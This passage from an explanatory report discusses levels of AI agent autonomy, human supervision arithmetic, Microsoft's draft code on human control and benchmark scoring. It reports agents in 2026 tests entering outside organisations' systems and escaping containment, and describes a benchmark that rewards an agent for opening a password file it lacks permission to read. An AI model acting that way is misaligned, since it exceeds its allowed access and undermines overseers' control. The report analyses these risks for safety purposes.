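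|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own output | Summarise each email |
| Router | Which fixed path the program follows | Send complaints to one department and orders to another |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Look up a customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue and what to do next | Look up the order, check the stock and arrange a replacement |
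| Fully autonomous agent | New code that it writes and runs | Write and run a new program for handling refunds |

Mitchell and colleagues reject only the last level, because an agent that can run any code it writes can get around the limits its designers set. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles. People discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems, which a machine with authority to respond might not have done.

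The levels describe control over software, which is an imperfect guide to danger. A multi-step agent with access to a bank account could do more damage than a fully autonomous one on an isolated computer. Handing over control doesn't always make people less safe. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, even though nobody approves each turn. But a Waymo car can only drive and can't write itself a new program, so it isn't the kind of machine Mitchell and colleagues want to prohibit.

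In 2026, agents from several leading companies entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic reported this of its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). These incidents support the worry about agents that can run code freely, and show that a test environment may fail to contain them.

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions helps only if that person pays attention. Suppose one in 1,000 proposed actions is harmful and the supervisor catches 80% of those. Then one in 5,000 proposed actions is harmful and still gets through. If the supervisor grows tired and catches only 20%, the figure is one in 1,250. Kulveit and colleagues treat supervision as teamwork, and would measure how many errors the supervisor detects and how long the supervisor's attention lasts. Team evaluation is more clearly useful here than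 in the debate about jobs, because testing the agent alone cannot show whether its supervisor would notice a mistake.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft is still building agents but gives their independence low priority. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft is evidence of what the company intends rather than how its models behave.

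Such a rule conflicts with how many agent benchmarks award points. Suppose an agent can complete a software repair only by opening a password file it has no permission to read. If the test checks only whether the repair works, an agent that stops and reports the problem gets nothing, while one that opens the file gets full marks. Training a model to raise that score would teach it to break the rule. The benchmark's designers could instead count stopping as the correct answer to this task and add similar tasks where the agent does have permission, so that an agent that always stops would also score badly.
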